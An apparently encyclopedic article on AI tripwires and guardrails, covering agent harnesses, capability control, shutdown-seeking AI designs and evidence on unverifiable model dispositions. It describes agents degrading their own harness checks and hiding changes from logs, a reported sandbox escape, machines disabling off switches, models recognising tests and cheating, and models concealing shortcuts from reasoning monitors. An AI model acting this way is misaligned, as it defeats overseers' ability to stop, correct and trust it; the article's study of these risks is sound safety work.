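# Tripwires and guardrails in AI safety: automatic suspension on predefined, observable conditions

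## Background: how an AI system runs and how it can be stopped

In AI safety, a tripwire automatically suspends an AI system when a sensor detects a condition that the designers defined in advance, such as a change in a program file that should stay constant. Another tripwire might halt a computer as soon as its outgoing network traffic passes a set limit, regardless of what the traffic contains. A guardrail is a safeguard that aims to produce good behaviour, either by training dispositions into the system or by judging the meaning of its inputs and outputs. For example, a guardrail might make a chatbot decline to explain how to make a nerve agent.

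Where a stop of this kind can act depends on what an AI system physically consists of.

### The parts of a running agent

The glossary in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute and more than 100 conference participants, distinguishes three terms that people often conflate. An AI model is a computer program, often created by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. Tripwires matter most for agents, because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output.

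The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses as its base model the open model gpt-oss-120b, which has roughly 120 billion weights. On a disk, the weights are an ordinary file that anyone with access can copy, move or delete. The file does nothing until a processor computes with it.

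The model runs on accelerator chips, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. The operator loads the model's weights into the chips' memory. A language model produces text a fragment of a word at a time, making a new pass through the weights for each fragment. The chips sit in a host computer, which has a conventional processor, a disk and an operating system. The host starts the job, feeds data to the chips and collects the results. A large model may need many chips spread over several hosts.

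A language model outputs text, and a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into actions such as opening files or sending mail. *SkVM* (2026) describes the cycle. The model receives a task and works through it in text until its output contains a tool call, which is a request to read a file, run a command or contact another service. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An agent looking for the cause of a software crash might repeat this cycle hundreds of times. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as *A* = ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, a model layer together with a harness. The model proposes the next step, while the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do and what carries over from one step to the next.

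This second half, the harness, affects how well a model performs on tests. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks for mobile apps on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The harness also contains many of the everyday limits on an agent. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's code can reach. A permission model sets which actions within those limits go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Gertler and colleagues point out that the two fail separately, since an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the project it was supposed to repair, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already left the sandbox.

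The last part is the network, which consists of the cards, cables and switches that join the host to other machines. The harness often runs on a different computer from the model, so even the agent's inner loop crosses a network. Nearly everything the agent does to systems elsewhere also crosses a network.

These parts differ in how far a program can change them.

| Part | What it does | What software can alter |
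|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Determine which output follows an input | Everything: any program with write access can retrain, replace or delete them |
| Accelerator chips | Carry out the arithmetic | Clock speed, power limits and, where the maker permits it, the chip's built-in firmware; the circuits stay as the factory made them |
| Host computer | Loads the weights, feeds the chips, keeps files | The operating system, drivers and logs, given administrator rights; the physical components stay the same |
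| Harness | Gives the model tools, memory and limits | Everything, including the tool list, the permissions and the activity log |
| Network | Connects the host to other machines | Addresses, routes and firewall rules; an unplugged cable stays unplugged |

An agent may alter its own harness. *SIA* presents a system that updates both its harness and its weights, and coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses. Gertler and colleagues describe a case where no single step looks alarming. An agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. They call this pattern progressive envelope degradation. Logging does not solve the problem, because an agent that can disable an approval can also omit the change from a log it controls. An agent that can change its harness may therefore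 be able to remove any limit that exists only there.

### Motivation selection and capability control

The usual classification of AI safety methods comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides them into motivation selection and capability control. The reference entry *Motivation selection method* defines the first as influencing what an AI wants to do and the second as restricting what it can do. Bostrom's motivation selection methods are direct specification (writing down the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system only modest ambitions), indirect normativity (specifying a procedure for the system to work out the right values) and augmentation (starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives and making it more capable).

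Capability control also comes in four kinds, which John Danaher summarised in 2014 in an article on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. One kind, boxing, limits the AI's contact with the world. Physical boxing means giving the AI no robotic arms and perhaps putting it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Informational boxing restricts what it can communicate, at the extreme to a terminal that prints only "yes" or "no". In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a mild version of boxing, in which an AI acts on the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even there. One difficulty Danaher reports is that a clever system might talk the person at the terminal into letting it out.

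Stunting limits the system by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Bostrom sees a dilemma here, because a system stunted too much is just another dull piece of software, and one stunted too little can overcome the limits. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals, for instance by building an AI whose final goal is to receive coded reward tokens that its operators can withhold. Danaher found it odd to classify this as capability control, reasonably, since the method works only if the AI has the goal of getting the tokens. Tripwires, the last method on the list, leave the system's abilities alone until it meets a predefined condition, and then shut it down.

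*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, raises the worry that capability control methods such as boxing, stunting and tripwires merely stall a dangerous system while a less careful developer elsewhere builds an unconstrained one. On that view, capability control only gives people time to find a solution. The guide allows that this may be too gloomy, because a constrained AI could still be useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation.

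### Sensor, decision logic and actuator

An automatic stop needs a sensor that measures something, decision logic that compares the measurement with a rule, and an actuator that carries out the stop. A household circuit breaker has all three. The sensor is a strip of two bonded metals that expand at different rates when they warm, so a heavy current through the strip bends it. The decision logic is the placement of a latch, which the strip pushes aside once it has bent far enough. The actuator is a spring and two metal contacts. The latch holds the spring back, and when it gives way, the spring pulls the contacts apart and the current stops. Most breakers also have a second sensor, a coil that becomes a strong magnet during a short circuit and releases the same latch within hundredths of a second.

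Under the international standard for household breakers, a breaker rated at 16 amperes must carry about 18 amperes for an hour without tripping, and must trip within an hour at about 23 amperes. Between those currents, either outcome is acceptable. An electrician choosing a breaker needs to know how much current the cable can bear, but does not need to foresee what people will plug in, because three heaters on one circuit and a fault in a washing machine can produce the same trip. After a trip, the contacts stay apart until somebody pushes the lever back, even though the excess current has gone, which engineers call latching.

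For a computer running an agent, the sensor might be a counter of the bytes that leave the machine, the logic a comparison with an hourly limit, and the actuator a relay that cuts the network link. Danaher uses similar words for the AI itself, which takes in data through sensors and acts through actuators, but the stop's sensors and actuators should be separate devices. The stop's three elements can sit in different parts of the system, and losing any one of them disables the stop. If the count is in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can reset it. If the limit is in the harness's settings, changing those settings can raise it. If the actuator is a halt command that the harness has to execute, it has no effect once the code that executes it is removed.

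A kill switch, in contrast, consists of an actuator alone. A person or an authority does the sensing and takes the decision.

### Suspension, throttling and permanent shutdown

Suspension halts a system but preserves its state so that it can be restarted later. Much of this is routine for agents built on language models, because the weights normally stay constant while the agent works and most of what changes during a task is text and files that the harness holds. Gertler and colleagues count saving and resuming among the ordinary functions of a harness, and give the example of a research agent that saves its notes after each stage and can resume work from them.

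Stopping an agent, however, does not pause anything outside it. An email sent a second before the stop has still been sent, a copy of the agent on another machine keeps running, and a half-finished database change may be worse than either a finished one or none.

Throttling slows a system by restricting it to fewer chips, a lower clock speed or a set number of requests per minute. Users keep a degraded service, and supervisors gain time. But a slowed agent can still cause harm, and if one short command is enough to cause it, throttling does little more than delay it. Throttling resembles stunting, except that an operator applies it to a running system and can lift it again.

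Permanent shutdown ends the run for good and may include deleting the weights. Deletion prevents a careless restart if no other copy exists. It also destroys evidence, since investigators can no longer rerun the model to find out what went wrong. In the IEET article, a project that crosses one of Bostrom's tripwires is "shut down and destroyed". If a tripwire suspends the system instead, operators can undo a mistaken stop.

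All of these measures assume a safe state, a condition that a stop puts the system into and that the designers consider less dangerous than carrying on. For a kitchen circuit, the safe state is "off". In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, Brian Clegg suggested that much the same might work for AI, and that Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary at the power station. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), the previous edition of the Singapore research agenda, gives reasons to think stopping an AI is harder. A system may run across many machines, so that there is no single plug to pull. It may also be in the middle of a critical task such as driving, in which case something else has to take over before the system can safely be switched off.

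### False alarms and misses

A tripwire can go wrong by firing when there is no danger or by failing to fire when there is. There are four possible outcomes, because danger may be present or absent and the tripwire may or may not fire.

| | Tripwire fires | Tripwire does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger present** | Correct stop | Miss |
| **No danger present** | False alarm | Normal running |

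A false alarm, or spurious trip, occurs when a tripwire fires and no danger is present. A miss is a dangerous event during which the tripwire does not fire. Both definitions depend on whether there is danger, not on whether the trigger condition (the measurable state of affairs that makes the tripwire fire) is met, so either error can occur in equipment that works perfectly. Suppose a tripwire cuts the network link when more than 50 gigabytes leave a machine within an hour. A scheduled backup of 80 gigabytes that sets it off is a false alarm, even though the counter was accurate and the rule applied. An agent that smuggles out 5 gigabytes an hour for three days moves 360 gigabytes without ever meeting the condition, which is a miss. Broken equipment, such as a counter that jumps or a relay that sticks, causes further errors of both kinds.

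Lowering the limit to 4 gigabytes would catch the slow leak but would also stop the machine during many routine file transfers. Raising it would let the backup finish but would miss larger leaks. With a given sensor, then, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Reducing both requires a better measurement, such as a counter that excludes traffic to the backup server.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

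In July 2026, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had bypassed its sandbox, reached the open internet and gained access to internal systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Two days later, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies that build the most powerful AI systems to maintain working ways to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A Senate bill proposing an "emergency button" followed in September.

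## What guardrails and tripwires are, and where the line between them falls

OpenAI's *Tripwires* documents a software library in which a tripwire is one component of a guardrail. Most writing on AI safety uses the two words for different approaches, which differ in what a mechanism tests, what happens when the test is positive, and where the mechanism is placed.

Guardrails have to interpret meaning. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests has to recognise them however they are worded, and a filter has to interpret the answers it checks. A tripwire only compares a measurement with its condition. Counting bytes, for example, doesn't require knowing whether they encode a weapon design or a holiday photograph.

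When a test comes back positive, a guardrail steers the system or makes it refuse, and the chatbot then waits for the next message, whereas a tripwire suspends the whole system.

Most guardrails sit close to the model, in its weights, in the harness or in a filter beside it. A tripwire works best out of the system's reach, ideally in hardware that the system cannot alter. Location affects how well a tripwire works but is not part of the definition, so a byte counter in the harness that halts the agent is still a tripwire, though not a secure one. A mechanism that leaves the system running is not a tripwire, however simple its test, because a tripwire must stop the system.

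### How usage varies

Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Guardrails Demystified*, a newsletter article on software security, applies "guardrail" to almost everything that constrains a model's behavior: training it to refuse, giving it written instructions about its role, and filtering its inputs and outputs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), use the word only for filters that developers add after a model is trained, which excludes trained refusals.

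IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes guardrails as designed to catch "clear, predefined categories". These categories can be less fixed than a tripwire's condition. "Hate speech", for example, is predefined only in that someone has named the category. Two careful readers can still disagree about whether a given sentence belongs in it, whereas they could quickly settle whether a machine has sent 50 gigabytes.

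The meaning of "tripwire" is no more settled. LessWrong's *Tripwire*, a glossary entry on an online forum, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment (roughly, goals that conflict with those of the developers) and automatically shuts the AI down. This definition describes what the designers hope to catch, which may differ from what their sensor measures. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) describes triggers that shut an AI down "if it gets too dangerous", but danger also can't be measured directly. In policy writing, a "tripwire capability" is an AI ability whose appearance should prompt people to add protections or pause, so the response comes from an institution rather than an automatic mechanism.

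The narrower definition has a practical advantage because one can use it to ask whether any given stop would still work if the designers had misunderstood the system's goals.

### From checks and balances to technical tripwires

The idea of tripwires is older than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper on question-answering AI, *Thinking inside the box*, places the forerunners of tripwires in a category called "checks and balances", separate from both capability control and motivational control. These methods aim to catch the early stages of dangerous behaviour "and then, presumably, terminate" the system. The paper focuses on detection and gives little detail about termination.

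One of its checks is a random audit. The operators ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and verify perhaps a thousand of the answers. They pick these at random after the AI has answered, so it cannot know which answers will be checked and be honest only in those. If all thousand are correct, the operators can be 95% confident that the true rate of false answers is below about 0.3%. This is reassuring about ordinary answers, but much less so about a system that needs to lie only once, because the sample could miss that lie.

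Another check is the honeypot, a tempting resource that the AI is ordered not to touch. The paper describes honeypots as important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap. It calls checks and balances in general "probably too uncertain to rely on" and presents work on motivation as more promising.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the idea to capability control, describing tripwires as mechanisms that automatically detect and react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". According to *Superintelligence 13*, they test the system's behaviour, ability or content without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some boundary. A behaviour tripwire might fire when the AI tries to open a forbidden communication channel, an ability tripwire when it passes a hacking test its developers expected it to fail, and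 a content tripwire when its internal workings contain something suspicious, such as a plan to escape.

The three have quite different requirements. Detecting an attempt to open a channel requires a sensor on that channel. Measuring an ability requires a good test and a system that tries to do well on it, because a system that deliberately answers badly will appear weak. Recognising a plan requires some understanding of how the system represents plans.

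Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, placed the line at this last requirement. They discuss the container in which researchers might test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. They define a tripwire as a system that monitors a running AGI and shuts it down if it detects an anomaly suggesting malfunction or danger. A semantic tripwire refers to the contents of the AGI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire refers only to aspects of the AGI's execution that do not depend on the algorithm, such as whether the AGI has modified itself.

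They also count intrusion detection systems, which notice code running where it should not, as tripwires. They borrow this reasoning from computer security. If failed attempts to break out have no consequences, an AI can keep trying and build on its partial progress. A tripwire makes each failure risk a shutdown, which would wipe out that progress.

Babcock and colleagues compare a semantic tripwire to the *assert* statement in many programming languages, which halts a program if a condition that should be true at that point is false. A payroll program might assert that no salary is negative. Unlike a payroll program, an AI might look for ways around such checks, so a semantic tripwire should be kept in memory that the AI cannot read.

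To write an assertion about a plan, a programmer must know how the system stores plans. In 2017 nobody knew which algorithms an AGI would use, so the three recommended leaving the contents of semantic tripwires for later and working on technical ones, and on where to place tripwires so that an AGI could not study them. That argument is now partly out of date, because many current models write out their intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, which another program can read, making a crude semantic tripwire easy to build. The written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the action, but technical tripwires avoid this problem because they do not rely on that reasoning.

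Babcock and colleagues note that an AGI with full control of its hardware might bypass or remove either kind of tripwire. They suggest that security boundaries inside its container could keep the AI from disabling the tripwires and from learning which ones exist.

### Seven mechanisms and where they fall

Trained refusals are the clearest examples of guardrails. Developers adjust the weights until the model tends to decline certain requests. No separate mechanism checks for a condition, and the system keeps running after a refusal. Because the tendency is part of the weights, anyone who can retrain the model can remove it.

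An output classifier is a separate program, often itself a language model, that labels what the main model writes. If the label is bad enough, the user sees a refusal instead of the answer. The classifier is outside the main model's weights, which is an improvement, but it still labels text by its meaning and leaves the system running, so it is also a guardrail.

OpenAI's Guardrails library packages checks of this kind. They run automatically on every request a program sends to the model, and a developer might configure one to look for hate or violence. If a check finds a violation, it triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire. This is an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program until other code handles it. By default, the exception blocks the request. A developer who wants to handle violations differently can set `suppress_tripwire=True`, and the program then receives the model's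 reply with a record of which checks fired.

Under the definitions used here, OpenAI's tripwire is the part of a guardrail that does the blocking. The name is understandable because triggering it stops a request, but the model remains available for the next one. The condition concerns content, and the mechanism runs in ordinary application code with a documented off switch.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be a guardrail or a tripwire, depending on how it responds to what it finds. Suppose a program scans an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent intends to mislead its operators. If the program replaces the suspicious step or sends the agent back to try again, it is a guardrail. If it suspends the agent, it is a semantic tripwire, close to the example that Babcock and colleagues give. The program makes the same mistakes in both cases, but a false alarm causes only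 a retry with the guardrail, while with the tripwire it halts the work.

Checking a spending limit requires no interpretation, because a payment service just adds up what an agent has spent and compares the total with a fixed amount, such as $500. If the service only declines the next purchase, the agent can keep working and try a cheaper one. The limit is then an ordinary restriction on what the agent can do, not a guardrail or a tripwire. If crossing the limit suspends the agent, the limit is a technical tripwire.

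Pandya and colleagues show that a guardrail, too, can begin from a bank balance. They object to filters that only flag and block, because inaction can be dangerous: an AI that refuses to steer a car approaching an obstacle at speed may cause the crash. Their alternative replaces a risky action with a safer one. It begins with a failure set *F*, for example all states in which the user's bank balance is below the monthly cost of living. A function ℓ(*s*) gives the distance between the present state *s* and failure. With a floor of $2,000, a balance of $2,600 gives ℓ = 600, and a balance of $1,700 gives ℓ = −300. The value of a starting situation *z* is then

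*V*(*z*) = max over policies π of [ min over times *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ].

*V* is the narrowest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure from now on. The agent can keep the balance at or above the floor indefinitely if *V* is zero or more, but cannot avoid failure if *V* is negative. A small language model learns to estimate the corresponding value for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy chooses another action.

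Suppose the agent wants to sign a one-year contract at $100 a month for a user who has $2,600 and no income. A spending limit set at the floor would not trigger until the seventh payment, while a well-trained predictive guardrail would flag the contract before the agent signed it. In simulated driving and shopping, Pandya and colleagues found that guardrails trained on such outcomes gave more accurate warnings than guardrails trained on labelled text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The predictive system is still a guardrail because it steers the agent and depends on a learned forecast. The spending limit acts later, but it needs no forecast and can be wrong in fewer ways.

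A network allow-list names the addresses that a machine may contact, and a firewall drops traffic to any other. As with a technical tripwire, the test is mechanical and the device can sit on separate hardware. The only difference is the consequence, since the agent keeps running after a blocked connection and can try other addresses. Allow-lists are a form of boxing, and Babcock and colleagues list network firewalls under "light containment", the cheap and convenient measures that they doubt would hold a superintelligence. An operator can turn the allow-list into a tripwire by setting the system to cut the machine off and suspend the agent after the first forbidden connection attempt, or the tenth.

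A kill switch is neither a guardrail nor a tripwire, because a person decides when to use it, not a predefined condition. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) notes that leaving the decision to people requires them to judge well whether the AI should stop and then to act on that judgement. He cautions that people may have trouble assessing the AI and may not want to give up the benefits of keeping it on.

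| Mechanism | What it tests | What follows | Where it usually sits | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | No separate test; a disposition of the model | The model declines | Model weights | Guardrail |
| Output classifier | Meaning of the output | The user gets a refusal | Between model and user | Guardrail |
| OpenAI's "tripwire" | Content, such as hate or violence | One request fails, unless the developer suppresses the exception | Application code | Guardrail |
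| Reasoning monitor | Content of the system's reasoning | A correction or a suspension | Beside the model | Guardrail if it corrects, semantic tripwire if it suspends |
| Spending limit | Total spent | A declined payment or a suspension | Payment service | Technical tripwire if it suspends, otherwise a plain restriction |
| Network allow-list | Destination address | A blocked connection | Firewall | Boxing, or a technical tripwire if a blocked attempt suspends the system |
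| Kill switch | Nothing; a person decides | A halt | Anywhere from a software command to a power cable | Neither |

### Shutdown-seeking AI

Every mechanism in the table has to work even if the system would prefer to avoid it, as a capable system may well do. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Thornley (2024), *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that it is hard to make an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Agents that satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they lose something by doing so.

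A small group of researchers proposes building an AI whose goal is to be switched off. This proposal is the hardest to classify under the definitions, because its supporters call it a tripwire but it works through the system's goals.

It has a mathematical ancestor. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. They define death as the point at which no further percept arrives. If ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the probability of percept *e* after history *h* and action *a*, the probability of dying at that step is whatever the percepts leave over:

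*L* = 1 − Σₑ ν(*e* | *h*, *a*).

A dead agent receives no reward, so it values death at zero. If rewards range from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible value, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. The same agent takes a fatal action as soon as it can if rewards range from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best possible value. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't normally change which behaviour is best, but it does here because the value of death stays at zero while all the rewards fall.

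Martin and colleagues thought this could serve as a tripwire. Existing proposals required somebody to specify a condition, and Martin and colleagues doubted that any condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They called the idea tentative, and conceded that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a considerable design problem.

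Their other results raise another problem for the tripwire, though they don't make the connection themselves. An idealised agent that has to learn about its environment grows more confident that the environment is safe each time it survives a risk of death, because it can't observe its own death, which would be the only evidence against this. A death-seeking agent that kept failing to die might therefore come to believe that the methods it had tried could never work.

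Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) describes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. An "unfriendly environment" prevents it from reaching that goal until it either does useful work or acquires a dangerous capability. If the developers fear hacking, they put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to somebody who can crack its cryptographic codes. If they fear internet access, they store the shutdown procedure on a website. An AI that has the feared capability uses it to get itself shut down instead of completing tasks.

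Shutdown is a much easier goal to define than human flourishing, since a fall in computer use below some threshold would do. It is also easier to finish, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can go on counting them, and gathering resources to count them better, because it can never be quite certain that there are a thousand.

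The best-known objection comes from a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, who warned that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off, for example by behaving badly. Goldstein and Robinson reply that operators could respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which would keep the AI running but with too little computing power to continue misbehaving. Cooperating would then get it shut down sooner. This may work if the AI is only a nuisance, but it is less convincing if the operators fail to notice the manipulation. Goldstein and Robinson say only that nobody has shown that a good enough environment is impossible.

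Conitzer gives the AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal, such as helping its users, in case it fails at the first. He places it inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, only strong enough to hold an AI whose abilities would not yet worry the developers. The outer one is as strong as they can make it. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits between the two. An AI that escapes the inner sandbox finds the switch at once, well before it could get through the outer wall.

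The inner sandbox needs an exit for each dangerous ability. For unrestricted internet access, Conitzer suggests a public web page, known to the AI, that releases it after a single visit. For manipulation, he suggests puzzles about what other people believe and intend, which should be easier than manipulating a real person. He prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never, because people might otherwise come to depend on a system for years before it reached the switch.

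He also sets out what would have to be true for the scheme to guarantee safety. Describe each AI by a vector that lists its level in every relevant ability. For every dangerous vector *c*, there must be a strictly lower vector *a* such that:

- (a) an AI at or above *a* can break out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point test an AI with a vector *b* between *a* and *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
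- (c) that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
- (d) the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

It follows that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Anyone building an AI with abilities *c* would first have tested one with abilities *b*. That AI would have escaped and switched itself off, and development would have ended there. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses the exercise mainly to show how hard it is to make such a scheme foolproof.

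Conditions (a), (b) and (d) concern sandboxes and developers. Condition (c) concerns what the AI wants, which has no counterpart in an ordinary tripwire. A circuit breaker's bimetal strip bends as it heats and opens the contacts automatically. In Conitzer's arrangement, the AI's escape is the sensor signal, and its choice to press the button replaces the decision logic. If training has given the AI some other goal, it will leave the inner sandbox, ignore the button and start trying to escape the outer sandbox, and the designers will have helped it get partway out.

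(c) can fail in several ways. In Conitzer's example, a language model has an earlier, higher-ranking instruction to complete every objective it receives, so it might delay its shutdown until it has finished the secondary task. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that learns to care about the button instead of the shutdown, and so disables the shutdown mechanism to keep pressing the button. They also acknowledge that their approach does little against an AI that hides its aims during testing or one whose goals later change.

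Conitzer describes his proposal as a tripwire that the AI "*wants* to succeed", and says that it combines capability control with motivational control. This description is fair because the scheme tests for ability and ends in a stop, as a tripwire should, but relies on a trained disposition to get from the test to the stop, and training dispositions is a guardrail method.

He mentions in passing a variant that is closer to an ordinary tripwire, in which a visit to the special web page could itself shut the AI down, with no button to press. The trigger condition is then an entry in a web server's log, and equipment outside the AI performs the stop. The disposition now serves only to make the AI visit the page. The old objection to honeypots was that a clever AI would recognise the trap and avoid it. This AI is trained to recognise the trap and visit anyway, so if the training has failed, it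 never visits the page and the tripwire isn't triggered.

### The York proposal: guardrails as layers of protection

Some people would drop the word "guardrail". dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) reports an argument among the staff of a digital agency, some of whom feared that the word gives clients a false sense of security. A guardrail on a motorway or a cliff edge is a tangible and fairly predictable barrier, and when it fails people can usually see the damage and where it gave way. A trained refusal has none of these properties. The model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, and nobody can see where the refusal failed by inspecting the weights. A roadside barrier is also separate from the car and works the same way whatever the driver intends, so the comparison suits a firewall better than a trained disposition.

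Safety engineers would rather use "guardrails" to mean layers of protection like those they place around critical functions, so that no single failure can kill someone. In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), John McDermid, who directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York, proposes building "so-called AI Guardrails" this way. Engineers put stronger controls first, such as engineered mechanisms with verifiable behaviour, and back them up with weaker ones, such as a person watching a screen, where the stronger controls are not sufficient alone. McDermid adds that the protective layers for AI should not themselves rely on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. He regards guardrails of this kind as a step towards using such models in safety-related applications.

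A mechanism's place in this ranking does not depend on whether it is a guardrail or a tripwire. A relay that cuts the network at a fixed byte count and an allow-list on a separate firewall could both rank at the top, though only the relay could serve as a tripwire. A kill switch ranks lower because a person has to activate it. A reasoning monitor built on a frontier model does not meet McDermid's condition, whether it corrects the agent or suspends it.

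The reason for that condition is partly arithmetic. If two layers each miss one dangerous event in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same event once in ten thousand. If both layers are language models with similar training, wording that gets past one will often get past the other, and the combined miss rate may be little better than one in a hundred. A byte counter has many blind spots, but rewording won't get past it because it measures only the amount of data.

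## The case for a stop that does not depend on understanding the system

If developers could reliably predict how an AI system would behave, nobody would need to count its bytes. The argument for tripwires starts from the fact that they can't, and it has five premises:

1. Nobody can yet verify an advanced AI system's dispositions, the ways it tends to act across all the situations it might meet.
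2. Many harmful courses of action pass through conditions that a sensor can observe.
3. Designers can list those conditions in advance.
4. Engineers can place the stop beyond the system's reach.
5. The people who depend on the system can bear the cost of wrong stops.

If all five are true, a tripwire adds protection that does not rest on verified dispositions.

Premise 1 is the reason to want such protection, and premises 2 to 5 are the reasons to think it is possible and practical. Premise 2 covers only "many" harms, and there may be others that no sensor would register, so the conclusion is only that tripwires add something to training, testing and guardrails. Later sections test premises 2 to 5. AI companies published a good deal of new evidence for premise 1 in late 2026.

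### Testing a model and reading its reasoning

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes the goal as knowing how far to trust a model in every situation it might encounter. Nobody can test a model in all of them, so OpenAI relies on fixed sets of test tasks, observations of models in use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

Scores on such tests have improved. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security startup that measured how often AI agents cheat, for instance by passing a check without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers had double-digit rates. Gray Swan wants a rate very close to zero because agents have many chances to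 cheat each day. If a company's agents had 10,000 chances a day, even the best model would cheat about 80 times.

A good score can also mean that the model recognised the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This happened because the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with noticing a test while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not a reliable measurement either.

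OpenAI found the opposite error. Models that often reason about how a test will score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests remained useful for ranking. But a developer who doesn't know whether a score is too high or too low can't correct it.

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, which has been one of the better sources of evidence about its dispositions but is easy to damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, while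 words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

Anyone who read only the words would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and did not involve a production model, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. Google now avoids training models directly against its reasoning monitors, according to the safety report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

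Written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model because the test that measures it did not exist yet.

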